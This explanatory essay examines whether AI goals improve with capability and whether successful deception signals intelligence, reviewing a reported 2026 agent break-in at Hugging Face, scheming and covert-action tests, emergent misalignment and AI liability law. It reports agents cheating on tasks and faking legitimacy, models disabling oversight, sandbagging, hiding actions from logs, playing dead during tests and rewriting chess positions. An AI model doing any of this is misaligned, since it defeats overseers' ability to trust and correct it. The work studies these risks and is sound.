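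Some agents also ran experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks, so that the others could learn something about the scorer. We would call this unselfish in people, but criminals also make sacrifices for their gang. The agents were helping each other cheat, so it would be odd to count this as a sign that intelligence improves goals. Training may also explain this behavior, since a researcher pointed out to METR that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate with other agents in certain cases.

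METR's figures on motives are less reliable than the passages it quotes. The records were so long that METR used AI agents to read most of them. These readers ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the break-in. METR says they made mistakes, often adopted the point of view of the agents they were studying, and could have lied without METR noticing. It also had no time to check carefully how the motives had been sorted. Its claim that many agents knew they were going too far depends less on this sorting, because people can read the agents' own words.

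METR did not investigate how the agents came to behave like this, but OpenAI's technical report contains a possible clue. In May 2026, during training, an agent couldn't complete a spreadsheet task because it had no access to some linked documents, and it tried to get around the restriction. A few days later another agent left a note asking whether anyone had a file it needed, and others found the note and began leaving their own. According to OpenAI, the research model that did most of the work in July had trained while a message board of this kind was available. Perhaps it had learned that looking for help outside the task sometimes worked.

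If so, the break-in fits the instrumental view. The agents had considerable skill, and training had given them a tendency to finish tasks by whatever means they could find. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes what they did as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks", which is accurate and doesn't imply that they were stupid.

### Preferences that fit together

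The break-in shows what some capable agents did in one unusual test, but not whether goals change as models become more capable. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) studied this by comparing the preferences of 23 language models of very different sizes. They wrote 500 short descriptions of things that might happen, such as "You receive a pet parrot" or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed each model two descriptions at a time and told it to choose one by answering only "A" or "B". They asked about each pair in both orders, because a model might favour whichever option came first.

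One sign of muddled preferences is that they run in a circle. If someone prefers tea to coffee, coffee to water and water to tea, we can't rank the three drinks. A model that chose at random from each pair would produce a circle a quarter of the time. Mazeika and colleagues found that the largest models did so in fewer than 1% of the sets of three sampled. Larger models were also more decisive, and gave the same answer more reliably when the question was reworded.

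Mazeika and colleagues then tried to explain all of a model's choices by giving each outcome a score. The probability that the model prefers outcome x to outcome y is

P(x ≻ y) = Φ( (μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²) )

- μ (mu) is the average value that the model places on an outcome.
- σ² (sigma squared) measures how much that value varies from one occasion to another.
- Φ (phi) converts the result into a probability, using the bell-shaped normal distribution.

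If parrots have an average value of 1 and goldfish 0, and each has a variance of 0.5, the number in brackets is 1 and the model should choose the parrot about 84% of the time. If both had the same average value, it would choose each half the time. The larger the model, the better scores like these predicted its choices.

Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in language models "in a meaningful sense". The preferences form a pattern, but a model could produce this pattern without wanting anything. A novelist can say consistently what a miser would choose without being a miser. A large model has learned more than a small one about what people tend to prefer, and this knowledge alone might make its answers more consistent. The experiment measures the preferences that models state when they have to choose between lettered options. The scores would be better evidence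 of goals if they also predicted what the models did in long tasks, when nobody was asking about their preferences.

Even if the scores describe goals, consistent goals need not be good ones. A paperclip maximiser would never have circular preferences, because it could rank everything by the number of paperclips. Mazeika and colleagues also report some disturbing preferences, including cases in which models valued themselves above humans. The growing consistency might encourage supporters of reflective intelligence, since someone who examined their own goals would presumably start by removing the contradictions. But these supporters expect reflection to do more than remove contradictions, and the study provides no evidence that it does.

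Mazeika and colleagues also retrained a model to match the preferences of a citizen assembly, a group of people chosen to deliberate on behalf of the public. This reduced its political bias, including in situations the training had not covered. So developers can change a model's preferences without waiting for it to become more intelligent.

### Consistent errors and random ones

A system that does the wrong thing may be pursuing the wrong goal, or it may not be pursuing any goal very well. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure how much of each there is. They gave models the same task many times and divided their errors into two parts:

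error = bias² + variance

Bias is the part that stays the same from one attempt to the next. Variance is the part that changes. If an archer's arrows all land together to the left of the target, the problem is bias, and if they land all over the place, it is variance. Hägele and colleagues then define

error-incoherence = variance / error

A value of 0 means that a model always makes the same mistakes, and a value of 1 means that its mistakes are entirely inconsistent.

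A model can become more accurate and more incoherent at the same time. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 6 and a variance of 4, so its error is 10 and its incoherence is 0.4. A larger model has a squared bias of 1 and a variance of 3, so its error is 4 and its incoherence is 0.75. The larger model has less of both kinds of error, but variance, the random kind, makes up a larger share of the total.

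Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family of models on science questions, general knowledge, software repairs and questions about AI safety. In most experiments they collected at least 30 answers to each question. The longer a model spent reasoning or acting, the more of its error was random. This was partly because harder tasks take longer, but the pattern also held across attempts at the same question. When a model reasoned for longer than usual, its accuracy was about the same but its errors were less consistent.

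The effect of size was less clear. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy questions. On the hardest questions, their errors were at least as random as those of smaller models, though Hägele and colleagues call this trend noisy. In a separate experiment, they trained small models of different sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the models got bigger, bias fell much faster than variance, meaning they learned the right target sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently.

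Goals did improve with ability in the limited sense that the larger models were closer, on average, to what their trainers intended. But the trainers had shown them the right target. If the trainers had chosen a worthless point on the surface, we would expect a larger model to find that more accurately too. The experiment therefore supports the claim that ability helps a model learn the goal it is given, but not that it leads the model to look for a better one.

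Hägele and colleagues infer that future AI systems will sometimes cause something like industrial accidents, but are less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. The break-in at Hugging Face is not a clear counterexample, even though hundreds of agents spent days on the same unauthorised project. METR found that over 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began quickly joined in. This would have been a very consistent error if the agents had been making separate attempts at the same task, but they were reading each other's messages, so we can't treat each of them as having independently decided to join.

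Hägele and colleagues believe that the measure of success in their tasks was close to what people wanted. Their results don't cover cases where it isn't, and they worry that models will then get better at raising the wrong measure, so that nearly all of their remaining error will come from the measure itself. An impossible task that an agent can pass only by cheating looks like such a case, so the two sets of findings are compatible. The break-in also involved random mistakes. Agents set off their own alarms and had to apologise to the others, and one announced a risky plan and gave the others about 40 seconds to object.

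*Utility Engineering* found that larger models are more coherent, and *The Hot Mess of AI* found that they sometimes aren't, but the two papers measured different things. *Utility Engineering* asked models to choose between options, such as a parrot and a goldfish, which takes one letter. *The Hot Mess of AI* tested them on tasks such as repairing a program, which takes many steps, each of which can go wrong. A person can likewise have stable preferences and be bad at following a plan.

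The developers in Case B could also use this to find out what is wrong with their agent, by giving it the same task 30 times and starting afresh each time. If it alters the tests twice and makes unrelated mistakes in several other attempts, it probably has no stable goal of cheating, and they should try to make it more reliable. If it alters them 28 times, they should look at what its training rewarded. They still couldn't tell from a consistent result whether the agent had misread the instruction, since it could misread it the same way every time.

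### How training changes goals

A small amount of training can greatly change how a model behaves. In 2025 a team led by Jan Betley took GPT-4o, which OpenAI had already trained to be helpful, and trained it further on about 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws without warning the user. Afterwards the model sometimes gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, saying, for example, that AIs should enslave humans. It did so about 20% of the time on a set of questions the team chose. A model trained on examples in which users asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class, learned to write the code but did not become malicious in general.

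Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, describe it as broad but uneven, since a model may behave much worse on some questions than on others. They tested whether changing the schedule of the extra training would let a model learn the narrow task equally well while behaving better in general, but found no strong example of this. They also found that a model's internal activity before the extra training could help predict how well it would behave on particular questions afterwards, so the result depends on what was already in the model as well as on the new examples.

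The misread-goal argument doesn't explain these results. The questions people asked Betley's model were clear, and a few thousand examples of bad code probably didn't stop it from interpreting them correctly. A loss of intelligence is also an unlikely explanation, because the extra training was tiny compared with the training that gave the model its abilities. To rule it out, researchers would have to test a range of abilities before and after the extra training.

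The results suggest that a language model's goals are connected, so a developer who changes one may change others without meaning to. This gives some support to people who doubt that engineers can give an intelligent machine any goal they like without changing anything else about it. But the connection is between one kind of bad conduct and another. It doesn't show that a more intelligent model would resist the bad examples, and a model that learns more readily might generalize from them sooner.

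Because training has such large effects, we can't learn much about intelligence by comparing one generation of a company's models with the next. A new model is usually more capable than the last, but its developers have also changed its training. After the break-in, OpenAI's plan to prevent another included changes to both the early and later stages of training. If its future models behave better, that may be because OpenAI noticed a problem and worked on it. If they behave worse, that may be because rewarding models for finishing difficult tasks makes them better at finding both solutions and ways to cheat.

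The same caution applies to GPT-6.1 Astra. In September 2026 Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the model's planned October release after internal safety tests in which the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do. This is a good reason not to assume the newest model will be the best behaved. But we can't tell from "not reliably" whether it overstepped its limits more often than earlier models would have in the same tests. OpenAI may also have become stricter after the summer's incidents.

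### An experiment

To find out how ability affects goals, researchers need models that differ in ability and in as little else as possible. They could train models of several sizes on the same text, give them the same further training on coding tasks, and make three versions of each size. The first would be rewarded whenever the program passed its tests, even if the model had altered the tests. The second would be rewarded only for actually fixing the program. The third would not be trained with rewards.

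The researchers would then give every model new programs to repair, some of them impossible to fix, with tests that it could edit. They would run each task many times, separately so that no model could copy another. They would also use the two checks suggested earlier for Case B, reminding the model of the user's purpose in half of the runs and asking it in separate conversations whether a user would be content with altered tests. To catch models that always said no, they would ask the same question about an honest repair. They would read the chains of thought to see whether the user's purpose came up during the work.

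The main positions predict different results:

- If cheating comes from misreading the goal, models should alter the tests less as their answers in the separate conversations improve, whatever their training rewarded. The reminder should stop most of the cheating that remains.
- On the instrumental view, larger models should know better what users want, but the versions that earned rewards for altered tests should go on altering them. The largest might do so more selectively, when they expected to get away with it.
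- If intelligence brings better ends, larger models should alter the tests less often even when training rewarded it, especially if they had time to consider whether this was worth doing.

People who regard AI systems as tools need not expect any particular one of these results. But those who think the agent is only malfunctioning should expect the trouble to stop when the researchers lock the tests. If the agent then finds another way to make a broken program appear to work, its behaviour is easier to predict by thinking of it as pursuing a goal. A sceptic about the word "intelligent" would be satisfied with the table of results.

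The third prediction needs an extra check. Language models learn from human writing, most of which disapproves of cheating, so a larger model might alter the tests less often because it was better at following the norms it had read, not because it had judged that cheating was wrong. To test this, the researchers could train some models to follow a harmful rule, such as never telling users about a safety fault, and others to follow a harmless but equally arbitrary one, such as never using the letter q in a file name. If larger models followed both rules more faithfully, ability would be making them better at following whatever rules they had learned. If they kept the harmless rule and dropped the harmful one, this would be the best evidence so far that ability can improve goals. Häggström could still reply that the models had learned concern for users from human writing and had judged the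 harmful rule by that.

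## Whether successful deception is a sign of intelligence

The fraudulent chatbot in Case A and the agent that hides its work in Case C both mislead people. A human swindler has to work out what his victims believe and what would reassure them, and most of us would call this a kind of intelligence. The chatbot's success therefore looks like evidence that it is intelligent too. But some critics see the deceit as a reason not to call it intelligent, either because an intelligent system would see that cheating pensioners isn't worth doing, or because only something with a mind can deceive.

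Some successful deception is good evidence of intelligence, but some requires no thought at all. According to *Human moral decision-making through the lens of Parkinson's disease*, deciding whether to lie requires the ability to imagine how things might be different and "theory of mind", which is psychologists' term for the ability to work out what others believe and want. Deception that requires both abilities is good evidence of intelligence. The harmless hoverfly needs neither, because birds avoid it simply for having stripes like a wasp's. *Efficacy in deceptive vocal exaggeration of human body size* uses the term "functional deception" for deceptive signals that evolve without any intention.

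### Deception among monkeys and apes

According to the Machiavellian intelligence hypothesis, primates evolved large brains mainly to cope with life in groups, where they compete with the same individuals they depend on. Deception is one way to get ahead in such a group. *Deception as a Derived Function of Language* describes a chimpanzee who heard an aggressive rival coming up behind him and changed the position of his lips to get rid of his fearful grin before turning round. Perhaps he knew the grin would show his rival that he was afraid, or perhaps he had just learned that these encounters went better when he didn't grin.

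Richard Byrne and Nadia Corp of the University of St Andrews tested the hypothesis in *Neocortex size predicts deception rate in primates* (2004). They compared records of deception in 18 species, which primatologists had collected over many years, with measurements of the animals' brains. Species with a larger neocortex, the outer part of the brain, deceived each other more often, even after Byrne and Corp allowed for how closely people had observed each species. Neither the size of the rest of the brain nor the size of the group made a significant difference.

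In the University of St Andrews' *Monkeying around* (2004), Byrne said that to deceive others successfully, a primate needs to learn quickly about many individuals, including their kinship, past quarrels and "perhaps even what they know". The "perhaps" is warranted because an animal could become good at deception by quickly learning which tricks work on whom, without thinking about what the others know.

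Later work weakened the link between deception and brain size. *Cooperation creates selection for tactical deception* (McNally and Jackson, 2013) scored 24 species from 0 to 3 for how many of three kinds of cooperation they engaged in: forming coalitions, sharing food and looking after others' young. More cooperative species deceived more, and when the analysis controlled for cooperation, neocortex size had no significant effect on deception. Brain size may still matter, because 24 species is a small sample and, if cooperation itself requires a large neocortex, controlling for cooperation would hide part of the brain's effect.

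A more basic weakness of both studies is that nearly all the records are anecdotes. The observers decided for themselves what counted as deception, and they may have been more likely to see it in animals that seemed clever. McNally and Jackson also think deliberate deception is probably very rare in animals other than humans.

McNally and Jackson used a simple mathematical model to explain why cooperation might encourage deceit. Suppose that nearly everyone in a group helps others but tries to refuse known cheats. A cooperator and a deceiver then gain, on average, the following amounts in each encounter:

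cooperator: b − c

deceiver: b(q + s − qs) − d

- b is the benefit of receiving help, and c is the cost of giving it.
- q is the probability that the deceiver's trick works.
- s is the share of encounters in which cooperators help even an open cheat, by mistake.
- d is the cost of carrying out the trick.

If b is 1.5 and c is 0.5, a cooperator gains 1. Suppose that s is 0.2, using the trick lowers the deceiver's gain by 0.1, and the trick works 80% of the time. The deceiver then receives help in 84% of encounters and gains 1.26 − 0.1 = 1.16, more than a cooperator, so deceivers spread. If the trick works only half the time, the deceiver gains 0.8, less than a cooperator.

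The deceivers in this model follow a fixed rule and don't need to understand anything. Deception spreads because it benefits the deceiver, and a machine could acquire it in the same way if its training rewarded the results.

A machine also does not have to be devious to be intelligent. Anderson (2015), in *AI Will Make Us Smart And Robots Afraid*, accepts that the need to manipulate others helped drive the evolution of human intelligence, but points out that engineers can build intelligence without it. One of his examples is a climate model, which predicts the state of the planet decades ahead without having to outwit anyone.

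### Games that reward deception

To pass Turing's test, a machine has to mislead the judge. In his 1950 paper, Turing suggested that it might deliberately make mistakes in arithmetic, since its accuracy would otherwise give it away. If deceit ruled out intelligence, no machine that passed the test would be intelligent. Deceiving the pensioners in Case A takes much the same skill, though there is an excellent reason to condemn the chatbot, since the pensioners, unlike Turing's judge, haven't agreed to take part.

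Successful deception can be misleading evidence of skill, because success also depends on how easily the victim is fooled. Even a program as simple as ELIZA convinced some people that it understood them.

Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, define deception as the "systematic inducement of false beliefs" in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. Their definition doesn't require a system to have beliefs or intentions. They chose it because they were interested in risk, and false beliefs can harm people whether or not the machine that caused them has a mind.

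Their best-known example is CICERO, which Meta built to play *Diplomacy*, a board game about making and breaking alliances. Meta tried to make CICERO honest, partly by training it on truthful messages. In one game CICERO, playing France, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then promised to defend England if anyone invaded there, and when England believed this, CICERO told Germany they were ready to attack. In another game a technical fault took CICERO offline for ten minutes, and it explained its absence by saying it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

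The plot against England took more skill than the excuse. CICERO had to tell England and Germany different things about the same part of the board, and what it told England was useful only if England believed it. The excuse may have been a phrase CICERO learned from human players.

Some of Park and colleagues' other examples required hardly any intelligence. In one experiment, researchers tried to remove AI agents that copied themselves too fast, and the agents learned to "play dead" during the test meant to catch them. Another example is language models repeating common misconceptions, such as that cracking your knuckles gives you arthritis. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, objects that a model may repeat a misconception because its training made those words likely, without any tendency to mislead. He thinks Park and colleagues' definition of deception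 is useful for classifying risks but too broad to explain why a system said something false.

### Whether a deceptive program is only a faulty one

In 2020 Heather Roff argued in IEEE Spectrum's *AI Deception* that AI agents could learn to deceive without a theory of mind. An agent might hide information or give false information to achieve a goal, without understanding what deception is.

Brendan Dixon, a software architect, replied in Mind Matters' *Machines Never Lie but Programmers… Sometimes* that deception requires a mind, so a program that seems to deceive has a bug. He imagines one of his engineers reporting that their product "lied" to a customer by tricking them into deleting text instead of copying it, and he would tell the engineer to fix the bug.

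Dixon is right about his own example. The program deletes the text whether or not anyone gains by it, so calling it a liar explains nothing. His argument works less well for Pluribus, a poker program that bluffs human players into giving up good hands. Its makers wanted it to win, and bluffing is part of good poker, so it is working properly when it misleads people. CICERO's false promises could count as a bug, because Meta wanted it to be honest. But that would mean only that Meta didn't want the behaviour, which could still take a great deal of skill.

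Roff and Dixon agree that the machines they discuss do not understand other minds, but they disagree about whether to call what these machines do "deception." Either could accept that a particular trick shows very little intelligence.

Park and colleagues argue that some AI systems may really have beliefs and goals, though their definition doesn't require this. They appeal to functionalism, the view that a mental state is whatever plays a certain role in a system, whether the system is made of neurons or silicon. If the best explanation of CICERO's excuse is that it wanted players to trust it, a functionalist has reason to say that it did. This argument wouldn't persuade Dixon, who denies that minds can arise from matter at all.

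### The tests by Apollo Research and OpenAI

Researchers use the word "scheming" for AI systems that covertly and strategically pursue goals their developers or users wouldn't want. *A testable framework for AI alignment* (2026) summarises tests for scheming in which Apollo Research gave several models goals that conflicted with what their supposed developers wanted. The models sometimes introduced subtle errors into their work or tried to disable the systems overseeing them. OpenAI's o1 kept up the deception in over 85% of its answers when Apollo questioned it afterwards.

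In September 2025 Apollo and OpenAI published a larger study of "covert actions", such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. They found such actions in models from several companies, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. After they trained o3 and o4-mini to consider a set of rules against deception before acting, covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% of o3's runs, and from 8.7% to 0.3% of o4-mini's.

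These figures may overstate the training's effect. The models often wrote in their reasoning that they were being tested, and Apollo and OpenAI found that the models took fewer covert actions when they thought so. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the models recognising the tests.

The figures also measure how often the models acted covertly, not how skilfully. A model that deceives people in 0.4% of runs could be as good at it as one that does so in 13%, just as an honest poker player may know how to cheat.

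### The comparison with ape language

Two months before that study, researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute had criticised the whole line of research. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares it with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs, and when she first saw a swan she signed "water bird". Many scientists thought they would soon be talking to animals.

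The psychologist Herb Terrace, at first an enthusiast, then recorded everything that passed between another chimpanzee, Nim, and his trainers. He found that the trainers were prompting Nim without realising it. Nim's longest "sentence", of sixteen signs, was a jumble of requests for an orange. Nim could have learned that making many signs brought him food sooner, without learning any grammar.

Summerfield and colleagues see similar mistakes in research on scheming, including reliance on anecdotes. Park and colleagues and many others describe how GPT-4 got a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve an "I'm not a robot" puzzle by pretending to be a person with poor eyesight. Fewer mention that a researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit and operated the website on the model's behalf.

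Summerfield and colleagues also complain about missing comparisons. In one study of AI models playing chess against a strong program, the researchers counted unexpected moves as possible attempts to confuse the opponent, though the model might have simply played badly. Summerfield's team accepts the study's claim that o3 often cheated, since it tried to rewrite the board position in 74% of games.

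The stories in these tests can also make ordinary confusion look sinister. Researchers may tell a model both to achieve its goal at all costs and to shut itself down, then report that it sometimes resists shutdown. Summerfield and colleagues suggest telling a model to recommend one dessert while informing it that another is better. The model might be similarly inconsistent, but nobody would find that frightening.

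Finally, they object to saying that a model "pretends" or "understands that it is scheming" when it may only be playing a part. An actor who plays a gangster convincingly isn't necessarily willing to hurt anyone.

Most of these criticisms concern propensity, meaning what a model tends to do. Summerfield and colleagues distinguish this from capability, meaning what it can do, and they accept that there is good evidence that models can deceive people when told to. That evidence is enough if the question is only whether models have the skill. An actor playing a gangster needs to know how gangsters behave, and a chatbot that plays a bank official well enough to empty someone's account has the same kind of knowledge, whoever wrote its instructions.

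One of their points, though, is relevant to capability. They say a deceiver must keep an accurate picture of the facts while giving someone else a false one. A system that is simply wrong about the facts isn't deceiving anybody, and its false statements are no evidence of skill.

Papers from 2026 have mostly built on this critique. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, list other explanations for behaviour that looks deceptive, including ambiguous instructions, role-play and a trained habit of finishing the task. They also found that 18% of the scenarios in a widely used set of deception tests lacked the facts needed to judge whether an answer was deceptive. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) accepts that many experiments measure what models can do rather than what they tend to do, and looks for incidents outside the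 laboratory instead.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (October 2026) reviewed seven assessments of strategic deception and rated the overall evidence only "weakly plausible". In most of the studies, researchers had told the model to deceive or strongly steered it towards doing so. The Hugging Face break-in is harder to explain this way, because those agents tried to make their results look legitimate even though nobody had given them a story about deceiving their testers.

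There is better evidence that AI's skill at deception is growing. The AI ethics researcher Thilo Hagendorff found that newer language models could understand and carry out deceptive strategies that earlier models could not, and Summerfield and colleagues single out his study for its careful statistics. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) infers from his findings that deception will appear in AI whether or not anyone researches it. Shkolnikov points out that Hagendorff's tasks told the models what each character knew and gave them an aim that only deception could achieve. The study shows that the models could work out how to mislead someone, but not whether they would choose to do it unasked.

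### Designed, rewarded and planned deception

A system may deceive because someone designed it to, because training rewarded the results, or because it worked out that misleading its operator would serve a goal. How much ability the deception takes depends on how much of it the system devised itself.

In Case A the gang decided to deceive the pensioners. If the chatbot sent everybody the same letter, the skill would belong to whoever wrote it. But the chatbot's makers can't have prepared a reply to every doubt it answers. The police could test this by presenting it with victims who have unusual beliefs. For example, one might say she has just spoken to her bank and knows her account is safe. A chatbot that changes its story to fit has some grasp of what she believes, whereas one that carries on with the usual warning is probably following a script.

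Deception that a system learned through rewards may be a fixed habit, like the agents' trick of playing dead, or a flexible skill, like a good poker player's bluffing. Researchers can tell which by changing the situation so that the trick no longer works. For example, they might let the other players see a poker program's cards. If the program kept bluffing, it would have learned when to bet but not why bluffing works.

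Case C, in which an agent leaves some of its work out of the activity logs, requires the most care. Shkolnikov gives the example of a program that tosses one coin to decide whether to trade on secret information and another to decide whether to admit it. The two tosses are independent, so a quarter of the time the program will trade and not admit it, which an observer could mistake for a cover-up.

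Shkolnikov's remedy is to compare falsehoods that help the system with falsehoods that don't. The operator in Case C could give the agent 100 permitted jobs and record 100 occasions when it acts without permission. If the agent leaves 38 of the permitted jobs and 40 of the unpermitted actions out of the logs, it is just bad at keeping records. If it leaves out only 2 of the permitted jobs but 40 of the unpermitted actions, it is hiding what it did without permission.

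The operator could then test whether the agent takes account of what other people know by telling it, on half of the occasions, that there is a second log it can't edit. Falsifying the first log would no longer fool anyone, so an agent that was planning to mislead the operator should stop falsifying it or look for a way round the second log. An agent that merely had a habit of leaving things out would carry on as before. In experiments on two families of language models, Shkolnikov found some behaviour that looked deceptive but lacked the mechanism people might suppose was behind it. He also found direct evidence that what the recipient knew could affect whether a model preferred to mislead them.

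What the agent wrote before it edited the logs would be better evidence of why it left something out than any explanation it gave afterwards. Shkolnikov describes a game in which a person asks a language model to choose a secret number from 1 to 10 and reply only "DONE". When the person later asks for the number, the model might answer 7. If the person asks again from exactly the same point in the conversation, it might answer 3, so it hadn't chosen 7 beforehand. An agent could make up a reason for its missing records in the same way.

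Even after a positive result, the operator wouldn't know where the agent got its goal. It may have come from the operator's instructions, from training or from a strategy the agent had read about. Shkolnikov warns against assuming that a model invented a deceptive strategy just because nobody mentioned it in the task. But a person who learns a confidence trick from a book still needs skill to use it on a stranger, so the agent could deserve credit for carrying out a plan it didn't invent.

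The operator's experiment might also fail with the most capable agents. The models that Apollo and OpenAI studied behaved better when they thought someone was testing them, and an agent in Case C might likewise keep accurate logs if it noticed the experiment. The operator would need to hide the test among ordinary work, and even then a few weeks of accurate logs wouldn't prove that the agent can't deceive.

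## What the choice of name changes in law and in blame

The agent in Case C leaves some of its work out of the activity logs. Suppose that work overloads the company's servers, and a customer loses a day's business and sues. The court has to decide who pays, and meanwhile the operator has to decide what to do with the agent. Either might call it an intelligent agent, a faulty tool or, if somebody had turned it against the company, a weapon. The choice of name matters in practice if it changes who pays or what the operator does next.

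### The European definition of an AI system

The European Union's AI Act applies only to "AI systems", which *Article 3* defines as machine-based systems that operate with some autonomy and, "for explicit or implicit objectives", infer from their input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. The definition does not depend on whether the objectives are good or whether the system understands anything.

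The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) define an explicit objective as one that the developer encodes directly, such as a reward to maximise. An implicit objective is one that people can deduce from the system's behaviour, and it may come from the training data or from the system's interaction with its surroundings. A system's objectives can differ from its "intended purpose", the use the provider has in mind. For example, a company's virtual assistant may have the objective of answering questions accurately, while its intended purpose is to help one department with its work.

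This distinction applies to the coding agent in Case B, which altered the tests instead of repairing the program. Its intended purpose is to produce working software, but its training may have given it the implicit objective of getting tests to pass. The agent still counts as an AI system under the Act even though the two conflict.

Suppose legislators agreed that a machine with a false or devious goal is only pseudo-intelligent, and excluded such machines from the definition of AI. The fraudulent chatbot in Case A would then escape the Act's list of prohibited practices, which covers only AI systems. The police could still charge the gang with fraud, but the ban on harmful AI practices would not apply to systems people had built to do harm. A company accused of breaking the Act could defend itself by showing that its product had been pursuing a false or devious goal. A regulator would also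 have to find out what goal the agent in Case C was pursuing before it knew whether the Act applied, though it might need its powers under the Act to find out.

If people dislike the word "intelligent", legislators could replace "AI system" with another name and keep the present list of features, and companies would have the same duties as before. The Commission draws the boundary by technique. Its guidelines exclude, for instance, simple statistical methods such as linear regression and software that only carries out rules that people wrote. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice makes the final decision on where the boundary lies.

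### California's rule against blaming the machine

California has addressed the worry that companies will blame their software by barring defendants that developed, modified or used AI from arguing that it "autonomously caused the harm". Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46* gives the text of the law, which began as a bill called AB 316 and defines AI in nearly the same words as the EU does, including "explicit or implicit objectives". The state Assembly gave the bill final approval by 78 votes to 0 in September 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025), and National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026) lists it among the laws that took effect on 1 January 2026.

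Suppose the program in Case B calculates wages, and its hidden fault causes an employer in California to underpay a thousand workers. The workers sue the software company that used the coding agent. The company can't defend itself by saying that the agent altered the tests on its own. It can still argue that the fault didn't cause the underpayment, that nobody could have foreseen what the agent would do, or that the agent's developer was partly to blame. A court can decide these points without deciding whether the agent is intelligent.

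But the argument about foreseeability requires evidence of how such agents behave. The workers' lawyers might cite METR's finding that some systems cheat on tasks while aware that users wouldn't want it. A company that thought of its agent as a complicated tool might honestly say that it never expected the agent to touch the tests. The lawyers would reply that it should have, and they might find this easiest to explain by describing the agent as something that pursues passing results by any means it has. The company's liability could then depend partly on a description in terms of goals, even if no one in court called the agent intelligent.

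The critics of the word "rogue" feared it would help companies avoid responsibility. In a California civil case, a company can no longer avoid liability just by saying the machine acted alone. The rule doesn't affect what newspapers write or whom the public blames, and both can influence whether anyone sues.

### The bills against AI personhood

A legal person is anyone or anything that can hold legal rights and duties, and so can own property, make contracts, and sue or be sued. Companies are legal persons, though few people think a company has a mind. So someone can deny AI legal personhood without denying that it is intelligent.

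Idaho, North Dakota and Utah passed laws against AI personhood between 2022 and 2024, as Tony Rost describes in *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (The Regulatory Review, 2026). Similar bills were pending in Ohio, Tennessee, South Carolina, Washington and Missouri in June 2026. Oklahoma's House passed one by 94 votes to 2 in March, but it seems to have stalled. LegiList's *HB 3546* (2026) lists no action after 21 April, and HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) reported in June that the bill's sponsor, Cody Maynard, was looking for ways to revive some of his ideas on AI.

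Maynard compares AI to a tool, saying in SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight* that it "should not have any more rights than a hammer would". According to the Oklahoma House of Representatives' *Maynard AI Safeguards Pass First Committee* (2026), he aims to stop people from using AI to claim legal standing or avoid accountability.

The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* has the same aim but is more detailed. It would declare AI systems "nonsentient" and forbid them to marry, own property or manage companies. The owner or user who employed an AI system would be responsible for any harm it caused, and developers and manufacturers could be liable for defects. Calling a system "aligned" or "ethically trained" would not by itself excuse anyone.

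The rules about who pays would work just as well without the declaration about sentience. A farmer may have to pay for the damage his cattle do, even though cattle are sentient. If scientists showed that an AI system had experiences, Ohio could repeal the declaration and still make owners pay.

Rost agrees that companies shouldn't be able to shift liability onto their software, but he objects that none of these bills has an expiry date or requires anyone to revisit the question. He suggests that a ban could lapse after ten years unless legislators renewed it, or that legislators could be required to review it if a scientific body such as the National Academies found that the evidence had changed.

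Rost also worries about effects that the bills don't mention. In 1996 Congress barred the US Centers for Disease Control from using certain funds to "advocate or promote gun control". This didn't prohibit research on gun violence, but Rost reports that funding for that research fell by 96%. He fears that officials will similarly treat the inner states of AI as a closed question. He admits that the comparison is imperfect because the AI bills don't restrict research money. An agency funded by Congress has a strong reason to be cautious that a researcher studying AI in Ohio would not have. Still, he reasonably warns that a declaration can influence people it doesn't legally bind.

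### Penalties for the machine itself

The laws and bills described so far place liability on people and companies. The legal scholar Jack Balkin thinks the only important question for the law is which people and companies should be liable, since the law doesn't treat AI agents as responsible beings. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib argue in *How to Count AIs* (2026) that the law will also have to give AI systems incentives of their own.

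In one hypothetical case, set in 2030, someone lets an AI assistant speed up their home internet. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself and consults other companies' systems. Three months later the FBI arrives, because an AI connected the house to a defence contractor's network. Some of the systems no longer exist, and nobody knows which of them made the decision, or even how many separate agents there were.

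Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of AI identity that a court might need to establish. "Thin" identity connects an AI's action to the human behind it, so that the court can hold the right person liable. "Thick" identity separates AI agents from one another by their goals, so that a penalty affects the agent that caused the harm. They think thin identity won't be enough, because people will supervise agents less and less closely and won't be able to prevent every harm.

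Their solution is the "A-corp", a company that people own but AI systems run. It could own property, make contracts and go to court. It would act only through a secure digital certificate, so people could trace each official action to the company and its owners. Its AI managers would need its money and computing power to achieve whatever goals they had, so they would have reason to avoid fines and to share control only with systems that had the same goals.

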